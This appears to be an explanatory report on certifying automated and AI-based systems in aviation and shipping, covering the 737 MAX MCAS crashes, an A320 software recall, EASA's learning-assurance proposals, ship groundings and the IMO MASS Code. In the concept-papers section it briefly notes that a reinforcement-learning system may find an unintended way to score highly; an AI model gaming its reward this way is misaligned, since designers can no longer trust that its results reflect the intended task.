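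Engineers call it common-cause failure when one cause makes several redundant parts fail together, as when ice blocked several airspeed probes on Air France 447. Software is especially prone to it, because two computers running the same program with the same inputs will produce the same error.

Airbus reduces the risk by fitting each aircraft with different kinds of flight control computer, which have different hardware and run software written by separate teams. It is uncertain how much this helps. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Separate teams tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Different software is still better than identical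 software, but engineers can't multiply the versions' failure rates to estimate how often they will all fail at once.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings produce extra lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which pushes the nose up. A pilot pulling back on the control column would then feel less resistance than certification rules require near a stall.

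Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The first design acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when both the load factor and the angle of attack were high, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the load-factor condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation.

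The pilots could stop MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control column, which also move the tail. But if the angle still appeared too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS would move the tail again. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

Boeing's safety assessment classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the assumptions behind the assessment. The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and start correcting it within about four seconds, and would flip two switches to cut off the electric trim if necessary. A major failure is allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours, so one sensor could be enough. If Boeing had assumed slower reactions,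 the failure would have been classed as more severe and the design would have needed more protection.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the tail. It did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause that movement. Such a failure would also have set off a stall warning and made the pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the MAX found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

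Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain corrected it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker. The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the previous evening. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, they cut off the electric trim and completed the flight. None of these pilots knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual with the FAA's agreement.

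After the crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway tail and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software. An internal FAA analysis from December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes during its service life. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 suddenly read about 75 degrees just after takeoff. This crew did use the cut-off switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand with the trim wheel. They switched the electric trim on again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard. The two accidents killed 346 people.

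Inspectors should have caught the weak assumption, but many of the people checking Boeing's work for the FAA were Boeing employees. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's staff to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. A panel of international aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also found signs that Boeing put undue pressure on the employees who checked its work for the FAA.

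Regulators have practical reasons to delegate work to manufacturers. The acting head of the FAA told the US Senate in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The manufacturer's engineers also know the design better than anyone else. But the MAX shows that even when a regulator leaves routine calculations to the company, it still needs to see the assumptions that determine which calculations are necessary, and to be told when those assumptions change. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful late in the programme, and some of the FAA engineers who needed to know about the change were unaware of it.

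The redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it moves the tail only so far that pilots can still overcome it by pulling on the column. Boeing also changed the flight control computers so that they check each other, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground.

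The original software seems to have met its requirements, so following DO-178C more carefully would probably not have prevented either crash. Boeing made the error earlier, when it assessed how severe the failure would be.

### The A320 software recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots and lost some height before recovering. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital.

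Four weeks later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls. EASA issued an emergency directive the same day, in which it identified a malfunction of the elevator and aileron computer, one of the A320's flight control computers, as a possible contributing factor. A fast-moving particle can strike a memory chip and turn a stored 0 into a 1, which might change a small number into a very large one. Such strikes are more common at cruising altitude, where less air lies overhead to absorb the particles, so designers normally add checks that detect or correct the altered data.

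The Sun may not have been the source of the radiation. Some radiation specialists said it had not been particularly active that day and suggested a cosmic ray from further away. The remedy is much the same either way, because the computer has to cope with both kinds of radiation.

The action covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. On most of them, mechanics only had to reload the previous version of the software, which took two or three hours. Several hundred older aircraft needed different hardware. Airbus said fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for a fix by 1 December.

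Because the older version was an acceptable remedy, the update must have made the computers more vulnerable, and the approval process had allowed it anyway. Review after events worked much faster than it had for the MAX, partly because a safe version already existed and airlines could install it overnight. It also depended on a warning incident, in which nobody died.

### Why neural networks don't fit the method

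DO-178C assumes that engineers can specify what the software should do in enough detail to check the code against it. Developers use a learned component, such as a camera system that finds the runway during an approach, because nobody has managed to write such a specification. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledged that the usual breakdown of requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learned from data.

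Measuring test coverage doesn't help much either. The program that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, with few branches, so a test with one photograph may run nearly every line. The network's behaviour depends on numbers learned in training, so tests could cover all the code without showing an inspector whether the system recognises a runway in snow.

The remaining method is to test the network on examples, where the formula for failure-free tests applies again. To show with 95 percent confidence that the network misses fewer than one runway in 10,000, a developer needs to test it on about 30,000 images without a miss. The images must also be independent and typical of real use, so 30,000 frames from ten landings on sunny days would prove very little.

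A learned component might not have to meet the one-in-a-billion failure limit by itself. Designers could compare its answer with satellite navigation and ignore it when the two disagree. But they would still need to know how often both could be wrong at once, and how often the check would reject a correct answer when the crew most needed it.

### What EASA proposes instead

EASA's approach is learning assurance, which moves much of the checking from the code to the data and the training. EASA said the main difficulty is guaranteeing that a system trained on a sample will perform adequately on "unseen operational data" (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021).

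For the runway camera, developers would first define the operational design domain, including the kinds of runway, the distances and the weather. They would then collect and label images that cover those conditions, and keep some out of training. After training, they would test the network on the held-back images and on images with added disturbances such as glare or a dirty lens. They would test it again on the aircraft's computer, because converting a network to run on different hardware can change its outputs slightly. An independent reviewer would also check that the data covered the conditions defined at the start.

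If that first definition leaves out wet runways at night, the test images will probably leave them out too, and the system could test well without being tested in those conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, criticises EASA for giving developers no further guidance on how to define operating conditions, and proposes its own method. EASA has also funded research on the problem through its MLEAP project, which studied how to tell whether data is complete and representative, and whether a trained model will work on new data and tolerate disturbances.

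EASA classifies AI systems by how much people still do. Level 0 systems process information without any direct link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by presenting information or suggesting a decision. Level 2 systems work with a person and can make decisions or act automatically under that person's oversight. Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention while they are acting.

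FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews organise information and compare options, was a finalist in a competition EASA held in September 2026. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, said that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. That description would fit Level 1.

A system at a low level can still do harm, because a pilot who follows bad advice can crash an aircraft. Engineers therefore still have to ask how serious a wrong answer would be. EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on both the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. It also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the human role is realistic when things go wrong. That question would have improved Boeing's assessment of MCAS, even though the software contained no AI.

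The same reasoning applies to AI that helps engineers. Another finalist, Xcert AI, helps people prepare the evidence for certification. In EASA's view, such a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently checks its output. Otherwise, it needs approval to a standard that matches the risk.

### How far the rules have got

None of this is yet a general rule for aircraft. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It wrote the proposal's detailed specifications in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers only Level 1 and 2 systems that learn from a fixed collection of data, labelled or unlabelled. EASA will address generative AI and some other techniques later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Charlotte Bailey, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence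 AI Consultation*, reported that EASA also wanted to allow controlled experiments in lower-risk areas.

The first proposal is generic, and a second must fit it into existing rules for areas such as aircraft design, pilot licensing and air traffic control. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled the second proposal for the first quarter of 2026 and final decisions on the generic specifications for 2027. The second proposal is late. On 10 September 2026, AVweb still described it as a future step, and EASA had not published its responses to comments on the first proposal, whose comment period had closed in March.

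EASA has gone further in its concept papers, which are guidance and not law. It released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3, where the person may be somewhere else or not present at all (EASA, 2026). It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and facts. Explicit rules are easier to inspect than a trained network. A system that uses reinforcement learning may also find a way to get a high score that its designers didn't intend.

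A manufacturer does not have to wait for all of this. EASA can write special conditions, extra requirements for one particular design, and has said it was already using its first two concept papers this way. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Thierry Dubois expected the first approvals to be for systems that warn pilots when they are about to run off the end of a runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. Both kinds of system leave the response to the pilot.

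The FAA has moved more gradually. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and plans but has no equivalent of EASA's detailed specifications. The FAA intends to use existing approval methods as far as possible, start with lower-risk uses, and draw on standards written by industry committees. One such committee, run jointly by SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE, has been developing a process for approving machine-learning components in both the US and Europe.

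The FAA's main distinction also differs from EASA's, separating "learned" AI, whose training ended before approval, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. A learned network is at least the same on every aircraft, and engineers can repeat a test on it after an incident. If a network keeps learning, it may soon differ from the version the regulator approved, and the evidence for that version would no longer fully apply.

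## How much of a ship's navigation is automated, and who keeps watch?

On a typical merchant ship, an autopilot steers for nearly all of an ocean crossing while one officer, sometimes with a lookout, keeps watch on the bridge. The autopilot holds a course or follows a line that a person has chosen. Avoiding other ships is almost always still the officer's job.

### The equipment on an ordinary bridge

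A basic autopilot holds a compass heading and does not use the ship's position. If a current of half a knot pushes the ship sideways, the ship drifts 12 nautical miles off its line in a day, even though its heading stays correct. A track autopilot corrects for this by using the ship's satellite position to measure its distance from the planned line. It then steers into the current, by about two degrees for a ship moving at 14 knots.

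Officers plot the ship's route on an electronic chart display, usually called ECDIS, which also shows the ship's position. They enter the shallowest depth they are willing to cross, and the software warns them if the route or the water just ahead is shallower than that. The warning depends on a proper survey of the water.

Besides radar and its plotting computer, most merchant ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's name, position, course and speed by radio every few seconds. AIS can reveal a ship hidden behind a headland, but it also transmits any errors in that ship's instrument readings, and many small boats don't carry it.

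The last item, the bridge navigational watch alarm, checks that the officer is awake. Under the International Maritime Organization's standard, the officer must keep resetting a timer of between 3 and 12 minutes, usually with a button. If the timer runs out, a light comes on. If there is no response, an alarm sounds on the bridge 15 seconds later, and another in the master's or a backup officer's cabin 15 seconds after that. If there is still no response, a third alarm calls more of the crew.

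None of this equipment decides how to avoid a collision. Many radar sets let an officer test a turn on the screen before making it, but the officer has to choose which turn to test. A track autopilot will keep following its planned route even if a fishing fleet is in the way, unless someone intervenes.

### Three ships that ran aground

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with its autopilot following a programmed track. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its satellite antenna came loose, according to a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (1997). The satellite receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its compass and speed, a method called dead reckoning. The estimate did not allow properly for wind and current, which pushed the ship west at about half a knot for the next 33 hours. The ship ran onto a shoal near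 Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt.

The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes several safeguards that should have exposed the error. The receiver chirped for one second and showed "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. It had a connection for a louder external alarm, but nobody had fitted one. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot came from another manufacturer and did not read that mark. The autopilot's designers had expected a receiver without a satellite signal to send blank positions or none at all.

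As a check, the autopilot calculated a separate dead-reckoning position and would sound a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's by more than 200 metres. But the receiver was now making the same calculation from the ship's compass and speed readings, so the two positions agreed while both were wrong. This is a common-cause failure, which is also a problem in aircraft design.

An older radio navigation system on the bridge, Loran-C, was still working. The autopilot could use either source but could not compare them, and the officers plotted their hourly positions from the satellite receiver. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two that afternoon and found them about a mile apart. The error was probably more than ten miles by then, which is hard to reconcile with his testimony.

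The officers had other clues to the ship's position. The chief officer saw a radar echo about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He assumed it was that buoy, although glare kept him from seeing it. Lookouts later reported a yellow light, then red lights on radio towers that ships in the traffic lanes can't normally see, and finally blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He told the master he had seen the next buoy when he had not, partly because the receiver showed the ship on track. The depth alarm didn't sound because someone had left it set to zero, which the crew did in harbour to stop it sounding constantly.

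The NTSB found that the probable cause included the officers' "overreliance on the automated features of the integrated bridge system", along with poor training and design. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in "overseeing a faultlessly functioning system".

On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy's survey ship HMNZS Manawanui was mapping uncharted water beside a reef in Samoa. Its officers knew the ship's position but did not realise it was on autopilot. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the last minutes from the voyage recorder. At about 18:13 the ship went into autopilot on a heading of 340 degrees, towards the reef. At 18:14:47 the officer of the watch tried to turn right, but the ship did not respond. An alarm from the electronic chart began 33 seconds later, but the recorder picked up no comment on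 it.

The Manawanui had azimuth thrusters, propellers on pods that swivel to steer the ship or push it backwards. The officer ordered the thrusters to push backwards and raised the power, eventually to 100 percent, but the recorder shows both still pushing the ship forward. The thrusters seem to have responded to the orders for more power but not to the orders to swivel, so the attempt to stop made the ship go faster. It hit the reef at 10.7 knots, just over three minutes after the failed turn. Almost ten more minutes passed before anyone switched off the autopilot and regained full control. The ship sank the next day, after all 75 people aboard had left it.

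This was the same kind of mode confusion that occurs in aircraft. The crew believed the thrusters had failed, but the New Zealand Defence Force inquiry found no evidence of a fault in the steering or the power. The first step of the drill for a thruster failure is to take the ship out of autopilot, so following the drill would have solved the problem even though the diagnosis was wrong. The crew had planned to practise engineering failures that morning but cancelled the exercise because the reef was too close.

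The navy had also put a supervisor on the bridge for the survey, but this officer lacked the navy's endorsement for that ship and had not finished the thruster courses. The officer of the watch did have the endorsement, but that alone did not prevent the grounding. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists training and supervision among 12 contributing factors.

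At dawn on 22 May 2025, the container ship NCL Salten failed to change course on entering the Trondheim fjord in Norway and ran ashore at about 16 knots. It stopped seven metres from a cabin (Schuler, 2025, *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home*). The second officer, who was alone on the bridge, admitted falling asleep.

The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025) reports that the Norwegian Maritime Authority inspected the ship after tugs refloated it and found that the watch alarm had been off before the grounding. This was a port inspection, not a full accident investigation, but it is clear enough about which safeguard was missing. A second person on watch might also have woken the officer. According to a post in a mariners' forum thread, *Ship aground in garden near Trondheim, Norway* (2025),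 the lookout had gone off watch at 04:20. The post is weak evidence, but it would fit the usual practice of letting an officer keep watch alone in daylight and good weather.

Some ships don't have to carry the alarm. In 2014, the small cargo ship Nora Victoria ran aground after its skipper fell asleep. Norwegian rules at the time didn't require the alarm on cargo ships below 150 gross tonnage. The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on marine accident with Nora Victoria* (2015) recommended changing that.

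Even when the alarm works, a ship at 16 knots with the timer set to 12 minutes covers more than three miles before the first light comes on, which is a long way in a fjord. The alarm would also have made no difference on the Royal Majesty or the Manawanui, where everyone on watch was awake.

### Letting the computer avoid other ships

An autonomous navigation system takes over work that ordinary equipment leaves to the officer. It starts by combining data from its sensors. Radar measures distance well, a camera measures direction well and helps identify the object, and AIS supplies a name and a reported course. To combine these, the software has to decide which radar echo, camera shape and AIS broadcast belong to the same ship. If it gets this wrong, it may merge two ships into one or track a ship that isn't there.

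The software then averages the measurements, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose radar puts a ship at a bearing of 42 degrees with a typical error of one degree, and a camera puts it at 41 degrees with a typical error of half a degree. The usual method weights each measurement by one divided by the square of its typical error, so the camera counts four times as much and the combined bearing is 41.2 degrees. The software repeats this every few seconds to estimate the other ship's course and speed.

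Next the system has to classify the target, because the international collision regulations (COLREGS) treat types of vessel differently. A ship under engine power must normally keep clear of a sailing boat, a vessel that is trawling or a ship that cannot steer. These vessels can be recognised by their sails or by black shapes hung in the rigging during the day, and by the colour and arrangement of their lights at night. Developers generally use a neural network to interpret the images, so the system usually learns this step from data.

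The software can now calculate the closest point of approach. Let r be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and v its velocity relative to one's own. If neither ship changes course or speed, the time t until they are closest and the distance d at that moment are:

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

d = |r + v × t|

Suppose an autonomous ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship under engine power is 4 miles east and 4.5 miles north of it, heading west at 12 knots. Seen from the autonomous ship, the other is moving 12 knots west and 12 knots south. This gives:

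t = (4 × 12 + 4.5 × 12) / (12² + 12²) = 102 / 288 hours, or about 21 minutes

By then the other ship will be a quarter of a mile west and a quarter of a mile north, so d, the distance between the ships, will be about 0.35 miles. The software must act if its designers have programmed it to keep the ships at least a mile apart.

Under the crossing rule, the ship that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must give way and should avoid passing ahead of it. Here that is the autonomous ship. Suppose it acts after six minutes, when the ships are 4.3 miles apart. The software can try out several manoeuvres. These figures leave out the time the ship needs to turn or slow down:

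| Manoeuvre | Closest distance (miles) | Passes ahead of the other ship? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | No |
| 10° to starboard | 0.73 | No |
| 20° to starboard | 1.10 | No |
| 30° to starboard | 1.46 | No |
| 30° to port | 0.77 | Yes |
| Slow to 6 knots | 1.70 | No |

The port turn breaks the crossing rule and still leaves the ships too close. Slowing down has the best calculated result, but a large ship takes a long time to lose speed and the other crew may not notice the change. Of the starboard turns, 20 degrees is the smallest that keeps a mile clear, so a program designed to keep the ship near its route will select it. An experienced officer might well turn 30 degrees or more, because the regulations also require a change big enough for the other ship to notice easily.

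A small error in the other ship's estimated speed can change how close the two ships come. If the software takes no action, they would come within 0.1 miles of each other if the other ship's real speed is 11 knots, but pass 0.6 miles apart if it is 13 knots. The software therefore has to allow for a range of possible tracks and check again after turning.

### Rules written for people

The designers chose the mile in this example. The regulations give no minimum distance, and a mile that is sensible in the open ocean may be impossible to keep in the Singapore Strait. The regulations require action "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", and courts and experienced mariners have worked out what that means case by case. A programmer can replace such a phrase with a number, but the system then applies that number even in situations nobody considered, where it may be wrong.

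The ship that does not have to give way is an even harder case. It must at first hold its course and speed. It may act once it becomes apparent that the other ship isn't doing enough, and must act once the other ship could no longer prevent a collision alone. The regulations don't specify a distance or time for either point. A program that turns early as a precaution may turn into the path of a ship that was just about to give way. The crossing, overtaking and head-on rules also describe only two ships at a time. With four ships, giving way to one may mean turning towards another, and the regulations leave the decision largely to seamanship.

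Developers could instead train a system on recordings of real traffic. But the recordings include officers who turned too late or ignored the rules without causing an accident, so someone would still have to decide which examples showed good seamanship.

The requirement for a "proper look-out" causes a more practical problem, because it covers hearing as well as sight. In fog, a ship's whistle may be the first sign that it is there, and a nearby ship may radio to ask what another intends. Most autonomous systems cannot yet evaluate sound signals or radio calls, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026), and the new MASS Code sets no specific standard for doing so. A lookout also has to recognise when something unusual matters. On the Royal Majesty, the lookouts rightly reported lights that should not have been there, although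 radio towers on Nantucket would not have been on any list of targets.

### Who is still on board in 2026

The best-known autonomous cargo ships still carry crew. The electric container ship Yara Birkeland sails a short route in southern Norway. Its owner, Yara, said in about 2024 that the ship could leave the quay, cross and dock by itself while a navigator on board watched, though the crew still moored it by hand. Kongsberg, which supplies the ship's technology, reported that the crew had shrunk from five to three and would soon drop to two. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither is recent.

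The Norwegian grocery group ASKO owns two similar electric ships, Marit and Therese. Marit's builders designed it to cross the Oslofjord with nobody aboard. In July 2026 it still carried two people who could take control while it awaited final approval, according to Krogness in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*.

Engineers have moved ashore faster than navigators. In 2024, Kongsberg began a trial in which one chief engineer monitored the ships Yara Birkeland, Marit and Therese from a remote operations centre, a site on land where people can operate some or all of a ship's functions. The research institute SINTEF, which has worked on the rules for such ships, now says three ships sail without a chief engineer on board, presumably the same three. Monitoring pumps and power remotely is easier than keeping a lookout remotely, because engineers already do much of that monitoring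 on a screen.

The Maritime Executive describes China's container ship Zhi Fei in a photo caption as the first to complete a fully autonomous container voyage from end to end. That claim covers one voyage and doesn't establish that the ship normally sails without a crew. Recent figures for its crew are hard to find. Japan's MEGURI2040 programme, supported by the Nippon Foundation, tested autonomous navigation in 2022 on ferries and coastal cargo ships with crews aboard. Two of its later ships, the container ship Genbu and the passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto, also have crews. All of these are best described as crewed ships with autonomous functions.

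Vessels with nobody aboard are mostly smaller and carry instruments instead of cargo. Reach Remote 1, which is 24 metres long, inspects the seabed while a crew operates it from shore. Krogness reported that it emits 90 percent less and needs 75 percent fewer crew than the larger ships it replaces, but did not give the calculation.

Survey companies also run fleets of smaller uncrewed craft. OMS Group has opened a centre in Singapore for its long-range survey craft and says certified master mariners pilot them under continuous watch (MarineLink, *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore*). Ocean Infinity says a small team ashore can oversee several uncrewed vessels doing coastal surveillance in the Middle East. Its president of data services acknowledged that such vessels need more resilient systems and recovery plans made in advance, since nobody can walk to the engine room (Haagensen,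 2026, *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*). Both companies sell these services, and neither account includes a safety record. In August 2026, Singapore's port authority announced that it would test autonomous and remote operations with Ocean Infinity in port waters (CNA, 2026, *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations in Singapore*).

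For cargo ships, the savings depend on one crew overseeing several vessels. In the system Krogness described, the operators normally see only the most important information from each ship. If a ship has a problem, an alert notifies them and their screens switch to a full view of it. If several ships have problems at once, another crew ashore takes over some of those ships.

How often several ships need attention at once depends on what causes the problems. Suppose a crew oversees six ships and each needs the crew's full attention 5 percent of the time. If the problems are independent, two or more ships will need attention together about 3 percent of the time, and one standby crew could serve several centres. But fog or a failed communications link can affect all six at once, and the standby crew would then have to take over ships it had not been watching.

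## What must a ship prove before it can sail without a crew?

An owner who wants to send a cargo ship to sea with nobody aboard has to persuade the country where the ship is registered, called the flag state, that it will be as safe as a ship with a crew. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted the first global framework for doing this, the MASS Code, as resolution MSC.595(111). The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. It uses "should" rather than the "shall" of a binding treaty, and it binds an owner only if the flag state decides to enforce it.

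### Which ships the code covers

The code applies to cargo ships that come under chapter I of SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety. In practice these are ships on international voyages. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) gives the lower size limit as 500 gross tonnage. The code does not cover passenger ships, warships, high-speed cargo craft or government ships on non-commercial service. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships as far as they can.

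The code doesn't cover most of the vessels that already sail with nobody aboard. The 24-metre survey vessel Reach Remote 1 is almost certainly too small. The Yara Birkeland is much larger, but it isn't covered either, because it stays in Norwegian waters. National authorities can choose to use the code for such vessels.

The preamble's test for a MASS is whether autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces work that people on board would otherwise do. An ordinary autopilot could meet this test, because it replaced the helmsman long ago and chooses rudder angles without human intervention. But the code applies only where the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient, and those rules already deal with autopilots. Better automation alone therefore does not make a ship a MASS, and borderline cases depend on the flag state's judgement.

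A ship with people aboard can also be a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS). If an engineer ashore runs the machinery while officers navigate from the bridge, the owner should apply the MASS Code to the remote control of the machinery.

### From concept to certificate

Suppose an owner wants a container ship to sail between two countries with nobody aboard, supervised by a remote operations centre. The owner first writes a concept of operations, which describes the ship, its automated functions, the centre and the people involved. The flag state bases every later assessment on this document.

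The concept includes the operational envelope, which sets out the limits within which the whole ship can operate safely. Each system has its own operational design domain, and the envelope covers all the systems working together, including foreseeable failures. For this ship, the owner might propose winds of up to 30 knots, waves of up to three metres and a route with data coverage all the way. The code also suggests a traffic limit of "X" ships within six nautical miles, and the owner has to propose and defend a value for X.

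The next step is a risk assessment. Specialists list what could go wrong, from fires to software faults and cyberattacks, and show how the design removes or limits each hazard. They must also allow for common-cause failures, in which a single fault or event disables several systems. The code sets no failure rate comparable to aviation's one in a billion per hour, so the owner and the flag state have to agree on how to judge whether the ship is as safe as a conventional one.

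Approval has five steps, which may overlap:

1. **Preliminary design development.** The owner submits the concept, outline drawings and a first, high-level risk assessment.
2. **Preliminary design approval.** The owner adds a full risk assessment, a test plan, a list of the existing rules from which the ship deviates, and a summary of which tasks belong to people and which to machines.
3. **Testing.** Engineers test the systems and then the whole ship. The test plan should cover wrong and unexpected inputs as well as faults, and remote operators should take part in realistic trials.
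4. **Final approval.** The owner shows that the results meet the agreed criteria, and surveyors inspect the ship before the flag state certifies it.
5. **Operation.** Surveyors return every year. If the owner changes the concept, the affected part of the risk assessment has to be repeated.

During the third step, a ship may start work under a provisional certificate, which limits it to a stated area and period. The owner should add safeguards for this stage, such as keeping a crew aboard.

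The ship and the centre need separate certificates. The ship's certificate comes with a list of the centres approved to operate it, and a centre needs one certificate for each ship it operates. Surveyors have to test each pairing because a control station that works well with one ship may be incompatible with another's equipment. They may also need to return after a major software update, because an update can introduce a fault, as the A320 recall showed.

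### One failure, step by step

Suppose the container ship has two independent data links to the centre, and its envelope requires at least one of them to work. If one antenna fails during the crossing, the communications system is no longer working as designed, but the other link has enough capacity to keep the ship as a whole inside its envelope. In this degraded state, the ship can continue, and the operators should get an alert that it has lost its backup.

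Then the second link fails. The ship has left its envelope and should enter a fallback state that the owner defined and tested in advance. It might slow down, leave the traffic lane and anchor at a chosen spot. It has to do this by itself because nobody ashore can reach it, so the code requires anchors that can work automatically or remotely in a fallback state and machinery that tolerates a lost connection. The ship should also be able to notify its operators that it is entering the fallback state, but here it can't send the message, and they would have to infer what had happened from the loss of contact.

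If the anchor then drags in a rising wind, the ship has gone beyond its fallback state and the contingency plan applies. The operators might call a tug and warn the coastguard and nearby ships. If no one can quickly reach the emergency towing gear, it should be possible to deploy it remotely or automatically.

All of this depends on detecting that something is wrong. An autonomous ship with an undetected position error like the Royal Majesty's could stay in its normal operating mode until it ran aground.

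Liam Talbot, who co-chairs a group on autonomous ships at IMarEST, a professional institute for marine engineers, thinks this may be the most complex part of the code. In *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* (2026), he asks what measurements define the boundary, how the vessel can tell that it is getting close, and what evidence shows that its fallback behaviour is safe. The evidence needed changes along the route, so the code calls for more than one fallback state to be available at any time if the risk assessment shows a need.

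### The master and the operators

Every MASS has exactly one responsible human master at any time. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but each needs enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if there are "crew or persons on board".

Read literally, that condition causes a problem in a rescue. Under the code, the master of a crewless ship should help people in distress, and the ship should have a safe place for survivors and a way for them to talk to the centre. Once survivors are aboard, the ship has persons on board while its master is still ashore. The code makes no exception for this, though its drafters surely didn't mean to discourage rescues.

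Under paragraph 8.7.1, the responsible crew and remote operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise the system and check its decisions as appropriate, and intervene or override it if required. Remote operators need at least the qualifications that the international convention on seafarers' training requires, plus training in remote operation.

The navigation system should be unable to use a new or modified voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it. Designers may let the system avoid other ships without the master's approval, but it should alert the master if conditions force the ship to deviate from its plan.

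The override should be simple and take effect immediately. It should also be independent of the system it controls, because a frozen navigation computer may not respond to a command to hand over control. A separate override might have helped the crew of HMNZS Manawanui if they had thought to use it. The code also requires clear displays on the ship and in the centre showing who has control, and only one location may have control at a time.

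Unlike an override on the bridge, an override from shore depends on a data link, which can fail. The code requires the link to keep its full capacity after any single failure. In the example above, the operators could no longer override anything after a second failure.

### Does required oversight rule out autonomy?

Friedman (2026), a specialist in the law of the sea, wrote in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that the code seems to contradict itself. It defines autonomous systems as ones that work without human intervention, yet requires people to oversee them, so she questioned whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. She added that the code requires a minimum crew on board. She worked from a draft because the final text was not yet public.

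The final wording answers part of the objection. Equipment is autonomous if engineers have designed and verified it to determine its own actions, under specified conditions, without human intervention. This definition depends on what the equipment can do, which doesn't change when a person has the power to interrupt it. A lift with an emergency stop still carries passengers without an attendant. The argument about the minimum crew doesn't hold for the final text either, because the document that sets a ship's crew can assign posts to people ashore.

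Her doubt applies more strongly to paragraph 8.7.2, which states that operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations". It requires the responsible people to "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions, and to do this "without risk to the outcome of the task". Nobody can guarantee a takeover without risk. If "prepared" means knowing at every moment what the ship is doing and what is around it, the operator has to watch as closely as an officer on the bridge. The ship could then be technically autonomous and still need just as many people to watch it.

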